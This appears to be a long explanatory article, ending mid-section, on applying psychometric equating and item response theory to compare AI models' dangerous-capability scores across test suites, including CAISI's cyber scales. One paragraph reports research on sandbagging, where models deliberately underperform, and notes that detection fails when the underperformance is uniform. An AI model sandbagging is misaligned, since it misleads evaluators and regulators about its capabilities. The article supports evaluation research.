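Local equating can give surprising results when the tests differ in reliability. Suppose two models both score 70 on X. One has a true score of 62 and was lucky by 8 points, which is twice the typical error on X. The other has a true score of 78 and was unlucky by the same amount. On Y, their true scores would be about 38 and 50, and twice the typical error is 12 points. Local equating gives the lucky model 38 + 12 = 50 and the unlucky model 50 − 12 = 38, so the weaker model ends up with the higher score. Equity implies this result, since the same amount of luck would have moved both models further on Y, the noisier suite, but a regulator could hardly use the scores to rank the models.

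Holland and Dorans both objected when the *Journal of Educational Measurement* published the proposal with replies in 2013. In the abstracts listed by NCME, Holland called most of van der Linden's examples "worthless" and wrote that a potentially different conversion for every test taker goes "way past what equating actually does or hopes to achieve". Dorans argued that nobody ever knows a test taker's true ability, and that using an anchor score in its place would be hard to defend. He also thought the requirements van der Linden wanted to discard were useful and testable. Van der Linden replied that multiple conversions were necessary.

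Moses adds that local equating breaks the rule that everyone who takes a form should be scored the same way, and that it does not support comparisons between people of different ability. He recommends more reliable tests instead, and would use local equating's separate conversions only to check how far an ordinary conversion departs from equity.

For dangerous capability tests the critics seem right, because a threshold exists to compare models of different capability. Dorans's point about unknown ability is weaker for AI, since an evaluator can run the same model on suite X a hundred times and observe its score distribution directly. But the conversion also requires the model's score distribution on suite Y, and an evaluator who can run the model on Y doesn't need a conversion.

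### Why two developers' suites cannot be equated

| Requirement | Two developers' suites | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Fails, because each suite has its own specification | Rewrite one suite to the other's specification |
| Same conditions | Fails, because budgets, tools and scoring differ | Retest the models on both suites under one protocol |
| Equal and high reliability | Equality is unlikely, and developers rarely report reliability | Add tasks to the less reliable suite |
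| Equity | Fails whenever the suites differ in construct or reliability | Repair those first |
| Population invariance | Unlikely if the suites measure different skills | Repair the construct first |
| Symmetry | Holds for the linear and equipercentile formulas | None needed |

The correlation between two suites gives some evidence about whether they measure the same construct. Because of measurement error, two suites with reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.84 that measured exactly the same skill would correlate at about 0.90 (the square root of 0.96 × 0.84) rather than 1. The correlation across the 20 common models is 0.8, which suggests that X and Y measure somewhat different things. But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.92, so X and Y may still measure the same skill.

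A correlation of 0.90 between scores on two suites would not prove that they measure the same skills. More advanced AI models tend to do better on most tests, so suites that measure quite different skills may rank them similarly. The evaluator has to read the tasks to see whether they require the same skills.

Differences in conditions are easier to fix. An independent evaluator could run every model with the same token budget, tools, number of attempts and rule for counting successes, although this would not change the scores developers have already published. In the invented example, the evaluator would have to use the same conditions across both suites, not just within each one.

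Raising reliability takes more tasks, and Brennan gives a rule for estimating how many. Lengthening a test by some factor multiplies its ratio of true variance to error variance by the same factor. That ratio is 24 on X (384 to 16) and 5.25 on Y (189 to 36), so Suite Y would need about 4.6 times as many tasks, for example 230 instead of 50, to become as reliable as X. Running the same 50 tasks again would average out luck in the individual attempts but would not correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

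Making all these repairs would mean rewriting suite Y to X's specification, running it under X's protocol and making it as reliable as X. Y would then be a new form of X. Two developers can equate their scores only if they replace their separate suites with forms of a common one.

A reader who compares two developers' cyber scores also relies on a link, even if no one has calculated it. In another abstract listed by NCME, Dorans and Middleton use the term "presumed linking" for comparisons between tests that share neither tasks nor equivalent groups of test takers. They consider the assumptions behind such comparisons extreme and the interpretations dubious.

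### Parallel forms of one suite

Equating could work within a single suite. Developers need new forms for much the same reason admission tests do. Once the tasks are public, later models may have read the solutions during training.

To make parallel forms, the developer would first specify the number of tasks of each type, their intended difficulty, the token budget, the tools and the scoring rule. The developer would then write enough tasks for two forms and randomly split the tasks of each type between them. One form could go into use while the other stayed secret. Finally, an evaluator would run the same models on both forms under the same protocol.

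Suppose the evaluator does this for suite X, and the 20 common models average 53 on the new form instead of 50, with the same standard deviation of 20. The new form is 3 points easier, so the evaluator subtracts 3 from every score on it, and a 73 on the new form is equivalent to a 70 on the original. Kolen (1988), in *Traditional Equating Methodology*, calls this mean equating. It suits small groups of models because the evaluator estimates only one number, but it is reasonable only if the forms are so alike that they differ in difficulty by about the same amount at every score level.

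The choice of formula may matter less than one would expect when the forms are well matched. In *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, Benton and Carroll (2025) split each of 1,000 real Cambridge examinations into two forms that shared some questions. They drew a separate sample of 50 to 2,000 candidates for each form, applied 69 methods and compared the results with a conversion estimated from all candidates. The best method depended on the size of the samples and how much they differed in ability, but many methods were about equally accurate. Other methods consistently beat leaving the scores unconverted, so even two halves of the same examination benefit from equating. The smallest samples were more than twice as large as the group of 20 models.

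When the same models can't take both forms, for instance because a developer has withdrawn the older ones, the forms need some tasks in common. Kolen illustrates the reasoning with two groups of students. Group A answers 65% of the common questions correctly and Group B answers 75%, so Group B should score about 10 points higher if the two forms are equally difficult. But Group A averages 72 on Form 1 and Group B averages 77 on Form 2, a difference of only 5 points, so Form 2 is probably about 5 points harder. Kolen warns that this simplifies the actual calculation and that a full method might reach the opposite conclusion.

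According to Moses, the usual advice is that the common questions should number at least 20 or make up at least 20% of the test, and should represent its content. For AI models, the common questions must also stay secret. If newer models have seen them in training, those models will look more capable than they are. The evaluator will then judge the new form to be harder than it is and convert the newer models' scores to figures that are too high.

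Test preparation can also make a link out of date. The National Research Council reports that scores in Kentucky and North Carolina rose somewhat more on the states' own tests than on the national survey. The Council suggests that teaching had moved closer to what the state tests measured, which made those tests easier for each new group of pupils. Training AI models on tasks that resemble a published suite could have a similar effect. Models trained before the original form was published are therefore best for estimating the conversion.

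Such a conversion could also help detect contamination. A later model might score 85 on the published form but 73 on the secret one, which converts to 70 on the original scale. The 15-point gap would suggest that the model had memorised part of the published form, provided the gap was much larger than the errors of measurement and conversion.

A developer that replaces its suite every year would end up with a chain of conversions. In Kolen's example, each new form is one point easier than the last, so a 30 on Form 3 corresponds to a 29 on Form 2 and a 28 on Form 1. Errors accumulate along the chain. Moses recounts that from 1994 to 2016 the SAT programme linked each new form to four old ones, which made a wrong conversion easier to notice. Developers could do the same if they kept several old forms secret.

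If results were rescaled each year so that the models tested that year always averaged 50, a regulator could not tell from them whether models are becoming more dangerous. Rescaling this way would be simpler than equating, but Kolen points out that such a scale cannot show trends in performance, because the average stays the same however able the group is.

If the two forms follow the same specification and protocol, have equally high reliability, and yield the same score conversion in different groups of models, the developer can report the new model's result like this: "The model scored 73 on the new form of suite X. This is equivalent to 70 on the original form and is interchangeable with scores from that form, subject to the same margin of error."

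## Calibration: placing different tasks on one scale

Equating would require two developers to rewrite their cyber suites as forms of a single test, which they are unlikely to do. Calibration leaves the suites as they are. Both must still measure the same construct, but they can differ in length, difficulty and precision. For example, an evaluator could calibrate a suite of 20 easy tasks with one of 200 hard tasks if both measure the skill of turning software flaws into exploits.

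A strong model might solve 90% of an easy task suite and 40% of a hard one. Calibration converts both results into estimates of the same underlying ability, usually with item response theory (IRT), but it doesn't make the scores interchangeable. *An NCME Instructional Module on IRT Equating Methods* (Cook and Eignor, 1991) warns that many practitioners wrongly expect IRT to equate tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability.

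### Ability and difficulty in the same units

The simplest IRT model gives each test taker one number, its ability, and each task one number, its difficulty. The chance that the test taker solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and to 88% at two units above, and falls to 27% at one unit below. The unit is called the logit, or log-odds, because ability minus difficulty equals the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The new model in the invented example scored 70 on suite X. If it solved 70% of the tasks and they were all equally difficult, its odds of success were 70 to 30, so its ability is ln(70/30) = 0.85 logits above their difficulty.

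Psychometricians call this the one-parameter or Rasch model. Under it, two AI models that each solve 30 of the same 50 tasks get the same ability estimate, even if one of them solved more of the hard tasks. The two-parameter model adds discrimination, which is how sharply a task separates stronger test takers from weaker ones:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−[discrimination × (ability − difficulty)])

A model whose ability is half a logit above a task's difficulty has a 73% chance of solving it if the task's discrimination is 2, but only 56% if it is 0.5. Low discrimination may mean that success depends partly on luck or on some other skill. A third parameter can allow for correct guesses on multiple-choice questions.

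Moses notes that the more complex models fit real data better but are harder to explain. When tasks differ in discrimination, which of two tasks is harder can depend on the test taker. Suppose one task has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, and another has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 0.5. An AI model with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance of success on the first task and 44% on the second. For an AI model with an ability of 3, the chances are 98% and 78%.

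### Where the zero comes from

Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the differences between them, and therefore the predicted chances of success, unchanged. In the two-parameter model, doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving the discriminations would also leave the predictions unchanged. The data therefore don't determine the scale's zero or, in the two-parameter model, its unit. Software has to fix these by convention, and often sets the average ability of the test takers to zero.

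If two developers each do this with their own models, zero on each scale means the average ability of that developer's models. A score of 1.0 on one scale may represent more ability than 1.0 on the other. The developers need shared test takers or shared tasks to connect the scales.

The 20 common models in the invented example are shared test takers. They averaged 50 on suite X and 30 on suite Y. If all tasks within a suite are equally difficult, a typical common model's ability equals the difficulty of X's tasks and is 0.85 logits below the difficulty of Y's, so Y's tasks are 0.85 logits harder. The new model's ability is 0.85 logits above the difficulty of X's tasks, which makes it equal to the difficulty of Y's, so the model should solve about 50% of Y's tasks.

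Linear equating gave 45 instead, because it also adjusted for the smaller spread of the common models' scores on Y. The two-parameter model can reflect this with a lower discrimination for Y's tasks. Setting that discrimination to about 0.76 and re-estimating the tasks' difficulty to match lowers its prediction to 45 too. The choice of IRT model therefore changes the prediction by five points here.

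A real calibration estimates a separate difficulty for each task, which requires results for each task, not just total scores. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes a calibration of five AI benchmarks in which every model answered every question, with between 3,467 and 4,680 models per benchmark. Researchers have also placed different AI benchmarks on a common scale by using models tested on several of them. But dangerous capability suites have far fewer models in common.

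### A link through five shared tasks

Developers don't need to test the same models if their suites share some tasks. Suppose developer A has calibrated suite X with its own models, developer B has calibrated suite Y with its own, and five tasks appear in both suites.

| Shared task | Difficulty on A's scale | Difficulty on B's scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.9 | 0.7 |
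| 3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

These are the same tasks, so the average difference of 0.6 logits must come from the zero points. The tasks look easier on B's scale because B's models are more capable on average. Adding 0.6 to every ability and difficulty on B's scale converts it to A's. A model at 1.0 on B's scale is therefore at 1.6 on A's. Its chance of solving a task from suite X with a difficulty of 1.1, which it has never attempted, is

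P = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.6 − 1.1)) = 0.62, or about 62%

In the two-parameter model, the link must also adjust the unit. Cook and Eignor give an example in which 20 shared tasks have an average difficulty of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 1.06 in one calibration, and 0.43 and 0.97 in the other. Multiplying by 1.06/0.97, or 1.09, and then adding 0.29 converts the second scale to the first, so an ability of 1.0 on the second scale becomes 1.38 on the first.

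Five tasks and a few models make an imprecise link. Wright and Stone (1999), in *Connecting Tests*, give an approximate standard error for the shift between two one-parameter scales:

standard error = 3.5 / √(test takers per calibration × shared tasks)

If each developer had calibrated its suite with 20 models, the standard error would be 3.5/√100, or 0.35 logits. The 95% interval for the shift of 0.6 would run from about −0.1 to 1.3, and the model's chance of solving the task could be between 45% and 77%. Wright and Stone recommend 10 to 20 shared tasks and report useful results with as few as 50 people per test. Ten shared tasks and 50 models per developer would reduce the standard error to 0.16.

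The differences for individual tasks should all be close to the average, as they are in the table. Suppose task 5 had leaked into the training data of B's models, so that its difficulty on B's scale was −0.6 instead of 1.4. The average difference would rise from 0.6 to 1.0, and all of B's models would look 0.4 logits more capable than they are. Wright and Stone's check for individual tasks would flag task 5 even with 20 models per developer. It would miss a leak that lowered the difficulty by only half as much, although that leak would still inflate the estimated abilities of B's models by 0.2 logits.

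With three suites, one can also check that the shifts from the first scale to the second, the second to the third, and the third back to the first add up to roughly zero.

### Three assumptions

These calculations assume that one main ability explains performance on all the tasks, that results on different tasks are independent once ability is taken into account, and that the difficulty of a task does not depend on which models took it.

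A suite designed to measure a single ability may not do so. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, reports an analysis of 1,000 questions from bAbI, a test of simple deduction. The questions fell into three groups according to which animal was the correct answer. Scores therefore depended on which animals a model tended to choose as well as on its deductive ability.

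*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied IRT to 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. It found three broad dimensions, which it interpreted as strictness in refusing, truthfulness and the handling of harm in context. These benchmarks measure models' behaviour rather than their dangerous capabilities. But if a capability suite counts refusals as failures, its scores also reflect more than one dimension, because a single ability value can't represent both skill and willingness to answer.

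Equating total scores is less restrictive in this respect. *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions* (Dorans and colleagues, 2014) explains that the two total scores have to measure the same thing, but that this can be a mixture of several abilities. An evaluator could therefore equate two forms with the same mix of web and network tasks even if models' skills in the two areas differed.

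Tasks aren't independent when they share an obstacle. Suppose ten tasks all begin with breaking into the same server. A model that can't do this fails all ten, and the calculation treats one weakness as ten independent pieces of evidence. The ability estimate then looks more precise than it is. For the same reason, an evaluator shouldn't enter the 32 steps of a simulated attack as 32 independent tasks.

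The relative difficulty of tasks may depend on the models. If one developer trains its models heavily on browser code, for example, browser tasks would be easier for them, relative to other tasks, than for another developer's models. The position paper reports a somewhat reassuring test with 122 models and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. Leaving out each of 17 developers in turn barely changed the questions' relative difficulty (the average correlation with the full results was 0.999). But removing one developer leaves most of the data in place, and long cyber tasks may behave differently from exam questions. Rivera and colleagues caution that future models and new settings will need their own calibration.

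Even if all three assumptions hold, small samples are a problem. Cook and Eignor report that calibrating SAT questions with the three-parameter model typically required 2,500 to 3,000 test takers per question. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six AI benchmarks. Classical estimation methods could become infeasible for large benchmarks. Methods that could handle them sometimes gave unreliable rankings and task estimates when there were few AI models or the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. With 20 AI models, an evaluator should probably use the one-parameter model, even if it fits less well, and report wide margins of error.

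### Why a long scale can bend

Schools have long calibrated tests of very different difficulty. A vertical scale connects tests for successive grades so that schools can follow pupils' progress over several years. Tests for neighbouring grades usually share some questions, and these links form a chain from the lowest grade to the highest.

Linking grades is difficult because the content changes from one grade to the next. In Moses's example, schools teach division by whole numbers in the third and fourth grades, so pupils improve more in division during those years than in the fifth and sixth. Suppose that between the third and fourth grades pupils gain 1 logit in division but only 0.2 logits in geometry. A link based on division questions would put the two grades 1 logit apart, while one based on geometry questions would put them 0.2 logits apart. The two calculations measure different kinds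 of progress, so neither is wrong.

Psychometricians have compared vertical scales to a ruler that bends. On many scales from the 1980s, the spread of scores shrank in higher grades, which suggested that weaker pupils were catching up. Scales built without IRT showed a different pattern of growth. Nobody established the cause for certain, but possible explanations include early estimation methods and tests that measured more than one ability. Newer scales generally don't show this shrinkage.

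A long-running scale for AI cyber skills could become distorted in a similar way. As models improve, developers replace easy tasks with harder ones, which may require different skills. Short hacking puzzles might depend mostly on knowing standard techniques, while an attack on a large network also requires keeping track of a plan over many hours. A gain of 1 logit among weak models might then mean something different from a gain of 1 logit among strong ones.

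One remedy from school testing is to give pupils in all grades a scaling test that covers the whole range of content. Evaluators could run old and new models on such a test. They could also limit the scale to a narrow ability. Moses quotes the psychometrician Derek Briggs, who argued that vertical scales are plausible only for more narrowly defined abilities. By that reasoning, a scale for writing browser exploits is easier to defend than one for cyber skill in general.

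### What developers would have to share

To link their suites through shared tasks, developers would have to run some of the same tasks, release results for each task and follow a common protocol.

The protocol matters because a difference in test conditions can look like a difference in ability. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites the model LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU with one set of evaluation software and 48.8 with another. If the questions were all equally difficult, that gap would be about 0.6 logits, as large as the shift between A's and B's scales in the example. Batzner and colleagues found 31 different reporting formats in the results they collected, and they propose a standard format for recording test settings and, optionally, the results for each question.

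*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should release task-level data by default. Such data can reveal faulty questions and questions that nearly every model now answers correctly, neither of which shows up in a total score. Evaluators already have the results, so the extra work is mostly converting, checking and uploading them. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

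Task-level data might also expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A model that fails easy tasks while solving hard ones is suspicious. Rivera and colleagues prompted models to sandbag on certain categories of questions and detected 90% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 10%. This method worked less well when models underperformed uniformly, because their results then resembled those of weaker models that weren't sandbagging.

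The position paper suggests withholding some tasks, restricting access to verified researchers or delaying publication to reduce the risk that released tasks end up in training data. Tasks from dangerous capability tests could also help an attacker. A delay of some months may give a software company time to fix a flaw, but instructions for growing a dangerous virus will still be dangerous after a year.

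Restricted access is more promising. A government institute could hold the shared tasks and run every developer's models on them under one protocol. Developers could then publish task-level results under code numbers, such as "task 17: solved in 3 of 10 attempts", which is enough to estimate a task's difficulty without revealing its content. Outsiders would have to rely on experts with access to check whether the tasks measure the same construct. This seems an acceptable limitation, since publishing the most hazardous tasks would defeat the purpose of the testing.

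### Adding new tasks to an old scale

Developers also need to add new tasks without changing the scale. Recalibrating every task each time would change the abilities assigned to old models, and results from different years would no longer be comparable. Fixed-parameter calibration avoids this by keeping the published values of the old tasks and estimating only those of the new ones. For instance, if models with an ability of 1.6 on the old tasks solve a new task half the time, its difficulty is 1.6.

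*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) tried this on AI benchmarks, using a version of the two-parameter model that allows for several abilities. The researchers began with one dataset, chose a small set of representative questions as anchors and fixed their values. They then added other datasets one at a time, choosing new anchors from each. A new AI model had to answer only the anchor questions, and the researchers used its answers to predict its score on each full dataset.

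The method was tested on two collections of benchmarks, with 395 and 428 models. With 100 anchors per dataset, its predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error stayed stable as more datasets were added. Recalibrating everything each time was no more accurate. On the first collection, the predicted rankings correlated with the true ones at 0.88 with 25 anchors per dataset, compared with 0.82 for a simple average over 25 random questions. With 200 questions, the advantage almost disappeared (0.97 compared with 0.96).

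For dangerous capabilities, the main obstacle is the number of reference models required. On the first collection, results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable only at around 100. On the second, 25 were enough, but Habba and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions require at least dozens of models. Permanent anchors must also stay secret while the scale is in use, because a leak would distort results on every suite connected to them.

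### Unequal margins of error

Even on a common scale, some abilities are much less certain than others. A task is most informative when the model has an even chance of solving it. The formula for a task's information in *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) reduces to P × (1 − P) in the one-parameter model, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For 40 equally difficult tasks, this gives:

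| Chance of solving each task | Standard error (logits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.73 |
| 99% | 1.59 |

The usual method gives no finite ability estimate for a model that solves every task, because a higher ability would always fit the result better. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes generating new tasks near a model's level when the existing ones are too easy or too hard.

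Suppose developer A's best model solves about half of 40 tasks and has an estimated ability of 1.2 logits on A's scale. Developer B's model solves about 80% of 40 other tasks and has an estimated ability of 1.6 after conversion to A's scale. The standard error of B's estimate must also include the standard error of the link, 0.35, which raises the total from 0.40 to 0.53. If the assumptions hold, the regulator can report 95% intervals on a common scale of exploit-writing ability: 0.6 to 1.8 logits for A's model and 0.6 to 2.6 for B's. The regulator can't tell from these intervals which model is more capable. But if the danger threshold is 2.0, the whole interval for A's model is below it, while B's model might be above it and needs a more precise test.

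## Common scales for AI models tested on different benchmarks

Public benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare their models, rarely share tasks, but many models have been tested on several benchmarks. Researchers have used these models' scores to put dozens of benchmarks, from mathematics to programming, on one scale. In 2026 a US government centre published such a scale for cyber skill.

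### Joining benchmarks through the models

Suppose three benchmarks have no tasks in common, and three models have taken some of them:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 73% | 50% | Not tested |
| Model Q | Not tested | 27% | 12% |
| Model R | Not tested | Not tested | 50% |

The one-parameter formula used in calibration also works roughly for whole benchmarks. P scored 73% on Benchmark 1 and 50% on Benchmark 2, so its ability is 1 unit above the difficulty of Benchmark 1 and equal to that of Benchmark 2. Benchmark 2 is therefore 1 unit harder than Benchmark 1. Q is 1 unit below the difficulty of Benchmark 2 and 2 units below that of Benchmark 3, so Benchmark 3 is 1 unit harder than Benchmark 2. R's ability equals the difficulty of Benchmark 3, so R is 1 unit above P, although P and R have no benchmark in common. R is therefore 2 units above the difficulty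 of Benchmark 1 and should score about 88% on it.

This chain is only as accurate as the scores of P and Q. If P had seen some of Benchmark 2's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 27% on it, Benchmark 2 would really be 2 units harder than Benchmark 1. R would then look 1 unit less capable than it is, even though it never took Benchmark 2. When many models connect each pair of benchmarks, a single inaccurate score distorts the results less.

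### The Rosetta Stone scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks in this way. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind paid for the work. Their formula gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

This is the two-parameter IRT formula applied to whole benchmarks, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) and the slope replaces the discrimination parameter. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because models go from solving almost none to almost all of them within a short stretch of the scale.

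The data consisted of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a full table. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to connect the benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which used a consistent set-up, and others came from outside sources, where prompts and software often varied from model to model.

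The researchers fit the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to make the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. As in other IRT models, the data don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so the researchers gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

A capability score of 2.65 means little by itself, so Ho and colleagues suggest using the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as a yardstick. By that measure, o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between the two. They also use regression, a form of projection, to translate capability scores into the length of task a model can complete.

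The scale fits most benchmarks fairly well. On average, it accounts for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. However, the researchers seem to have fitted the scale to these same scores, so its predictions for a benchmark that a model has not taken would probably be worse. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain and probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

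Some of the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the scale predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension besides general capability, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

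These errors mean that the link between two benchmarks depends on which models took both. If most of the models that took both a coding test and an image test were Claude models, the coding test would look easier and the image test harder than if most were Gemini models. This is a failure of population invariance, and collecting more scores from the same developer's models would not fix it.

### What average scores leave out

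IRT normally uses results on individual tasks, but Ho and colleagues used each model's average score on each benchmark. Many developers and evaluators release only averages, so requiring task-level results would have excluded many benchmarks. However, averages can't show whether a question is faulty, a task is unusually easy for one developer's models, or a model fails easy tasks while solving hard ones.

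Another problem is that the scale depends on how people group tasks into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered them separately, its questions would count about twice as much, without any new data. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this. Their description of the fit also suggests that a score from a few dozen questions counts as much as one from MMLU, a knowledge test with about 16,000 questions.

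For dangerous capabilities, the number of separate tests covering each skill could matter a great deal. A developer with five tests of web hacking and one of network attacks would get a scale that mostly reflects web hacking, even if a network attack were the more serious threat.

### The US government's scale

In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with openly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). CAISI fitted a one-parameter IRT model to the results of 35 AI models on individual tasks from 16 benchmarks. It controlled the token budgets and the software that ran the models.

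CAISI reports ability in points, with 200 points corresponding to about three times the odds of solving a given task.

| Model | Estimated ability, with 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini are 51 points apart, which is within the combined margin of error of about 54 points if the two errors are independent.

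The odds refer to single tasks, and differences in benchmark scores can be much smaller. For example, two models might both solve four very easy tasks on a ten-task benchmark and both fail four very hard ones. If the weaker model succeeds half the time on the remaining two tasks and the stronger one 75% of the time, their average scores are 50% and 55%, even though the stronger model has three times the odds of success on each of those two tasks. In CAISI's own results, the largest ratio between Opus 4.6's odds and DeepSeek V4 Pro's on a whole benchmark is about two, on a test of abstract reasoning, and DeepSeek V4 Pro does better on all three mathematics tests.

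CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. Its ability was similar to that of GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. A lag in months depends on both the gap in ability and the pace of progress. If the leading models had improved twice as fast, the same gap in ability would have been a lag of about four months.

DeepSeek's own results, however, showed its model to be about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old, on the benchmarks it had chosen to report. CAISI responded that it had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, and that some were not public, so models were less likely to have trained on the tasks. It had also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, to rule out errors in how it ran the model.

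These are good reasons to prefer CAISI's comparison to one based on a developer's selection, but they don't show that eight months is the right figure for every purpose. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains, so abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, seems to have counted as much as all of mathematics, where the two were almost level. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the cybersecurity tasks and used IRT to estimate the rest of its score. Outsiders also can't inspect the non-public tests, which are kept private so that they stay out of training data.

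A similar disagreement arose in July over GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept secret. On its overall scale, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

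The July report used 15 benchmarks and defined its unit as 400 points for ten times the odds, which is nearly the same as 200 points for three times the odds. It dropped the abstract reasoning test from its current benchmarks and added ExploitBench, a test of browser exploits that Anthropic and OpenAI also use. Neither report mentions whether CAISI held the old task difficulties fixed. If it didn't, a score of 800 in May may represent a different level of ability from a score of 800 in July.

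### A separate scale for cyber skill

In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI fitted a second IRT model to cyber benchmarks alone. On that scale, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months old, so GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall. A regulator concerned about cyberattacks would have underestimated its cyber capability by relying on the overall scale.

Narrowing the scale to cybersecurity did not remove the problem of differing skills. The report's cyber results for four models show this:

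| Model | ExploitBench (share of steps towards full control) | CTF-Archive (hacking challenges solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are almost level at writing exploits, but GPT-5.5 solves far more of the hacking challenges. Mythos Preview is well ahead of GPT-5.5 on exploits and slightly behind on the challenges, although the gap on the challenges is within the margin of error. A single measure of cyber ability can't reproduce both columns. A regulator worried about attacks on browsers should look at the exploit column and would lose information by using a combined score.

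CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute later used the same approach in a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. CAISI notes that they could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. A common scale can still give an estimate when a model hasn't been run on every benchmark, but the estimate then depends more on the assumption that the missing tests measure the same skill.

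It is unclear whether this series will continue. A scale that regulators use for years needs an operator that keeps it running and that developers trust. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

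### When one ability is not enough

Safety benchmarks are harder to put on a single scale than capability benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026) found three dimensions in eight safety benchmarks and also tested whether fewer would be enough. The researchers estimated a separate ability for each benchmark, then asked how many underlying abilities could explain the differences between models. They used the 134 models with a valid score on every question.

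A single ability explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data poorly. Two abilities explained 69%. Three (strictness in refusing, truthfulness and the handling of harm in context) explained 77% and fitted the data well.

Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so abilities on two tests of harmful requests correlated at about −0.7 with ability on a test that penalises needless refusals. An average would make a model that refused everything look mediocre at both kinds of test, when it would do very well on the first and very badly on the second. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness (a correlation of 0.01), so a single safety scale could give the same score to a strict model that often states falsehoods and a lax one that rarely does.

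Capability benchmarks usually agree with each other much better. Ho and colleagues found that one number per model predicts most scores reasonably well, and a more capable model tends to be better at nearly everything. But this agreement may hide differences that matter for safety. If virology and cyber scores both rise with general capability, one scale will fit both well. A developer could still remove virology material from a model's training data and leave its cyber skill intact. The scale would then be wrong for a model whose developer had tried to make it safer.

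### Small and clustered groups of models

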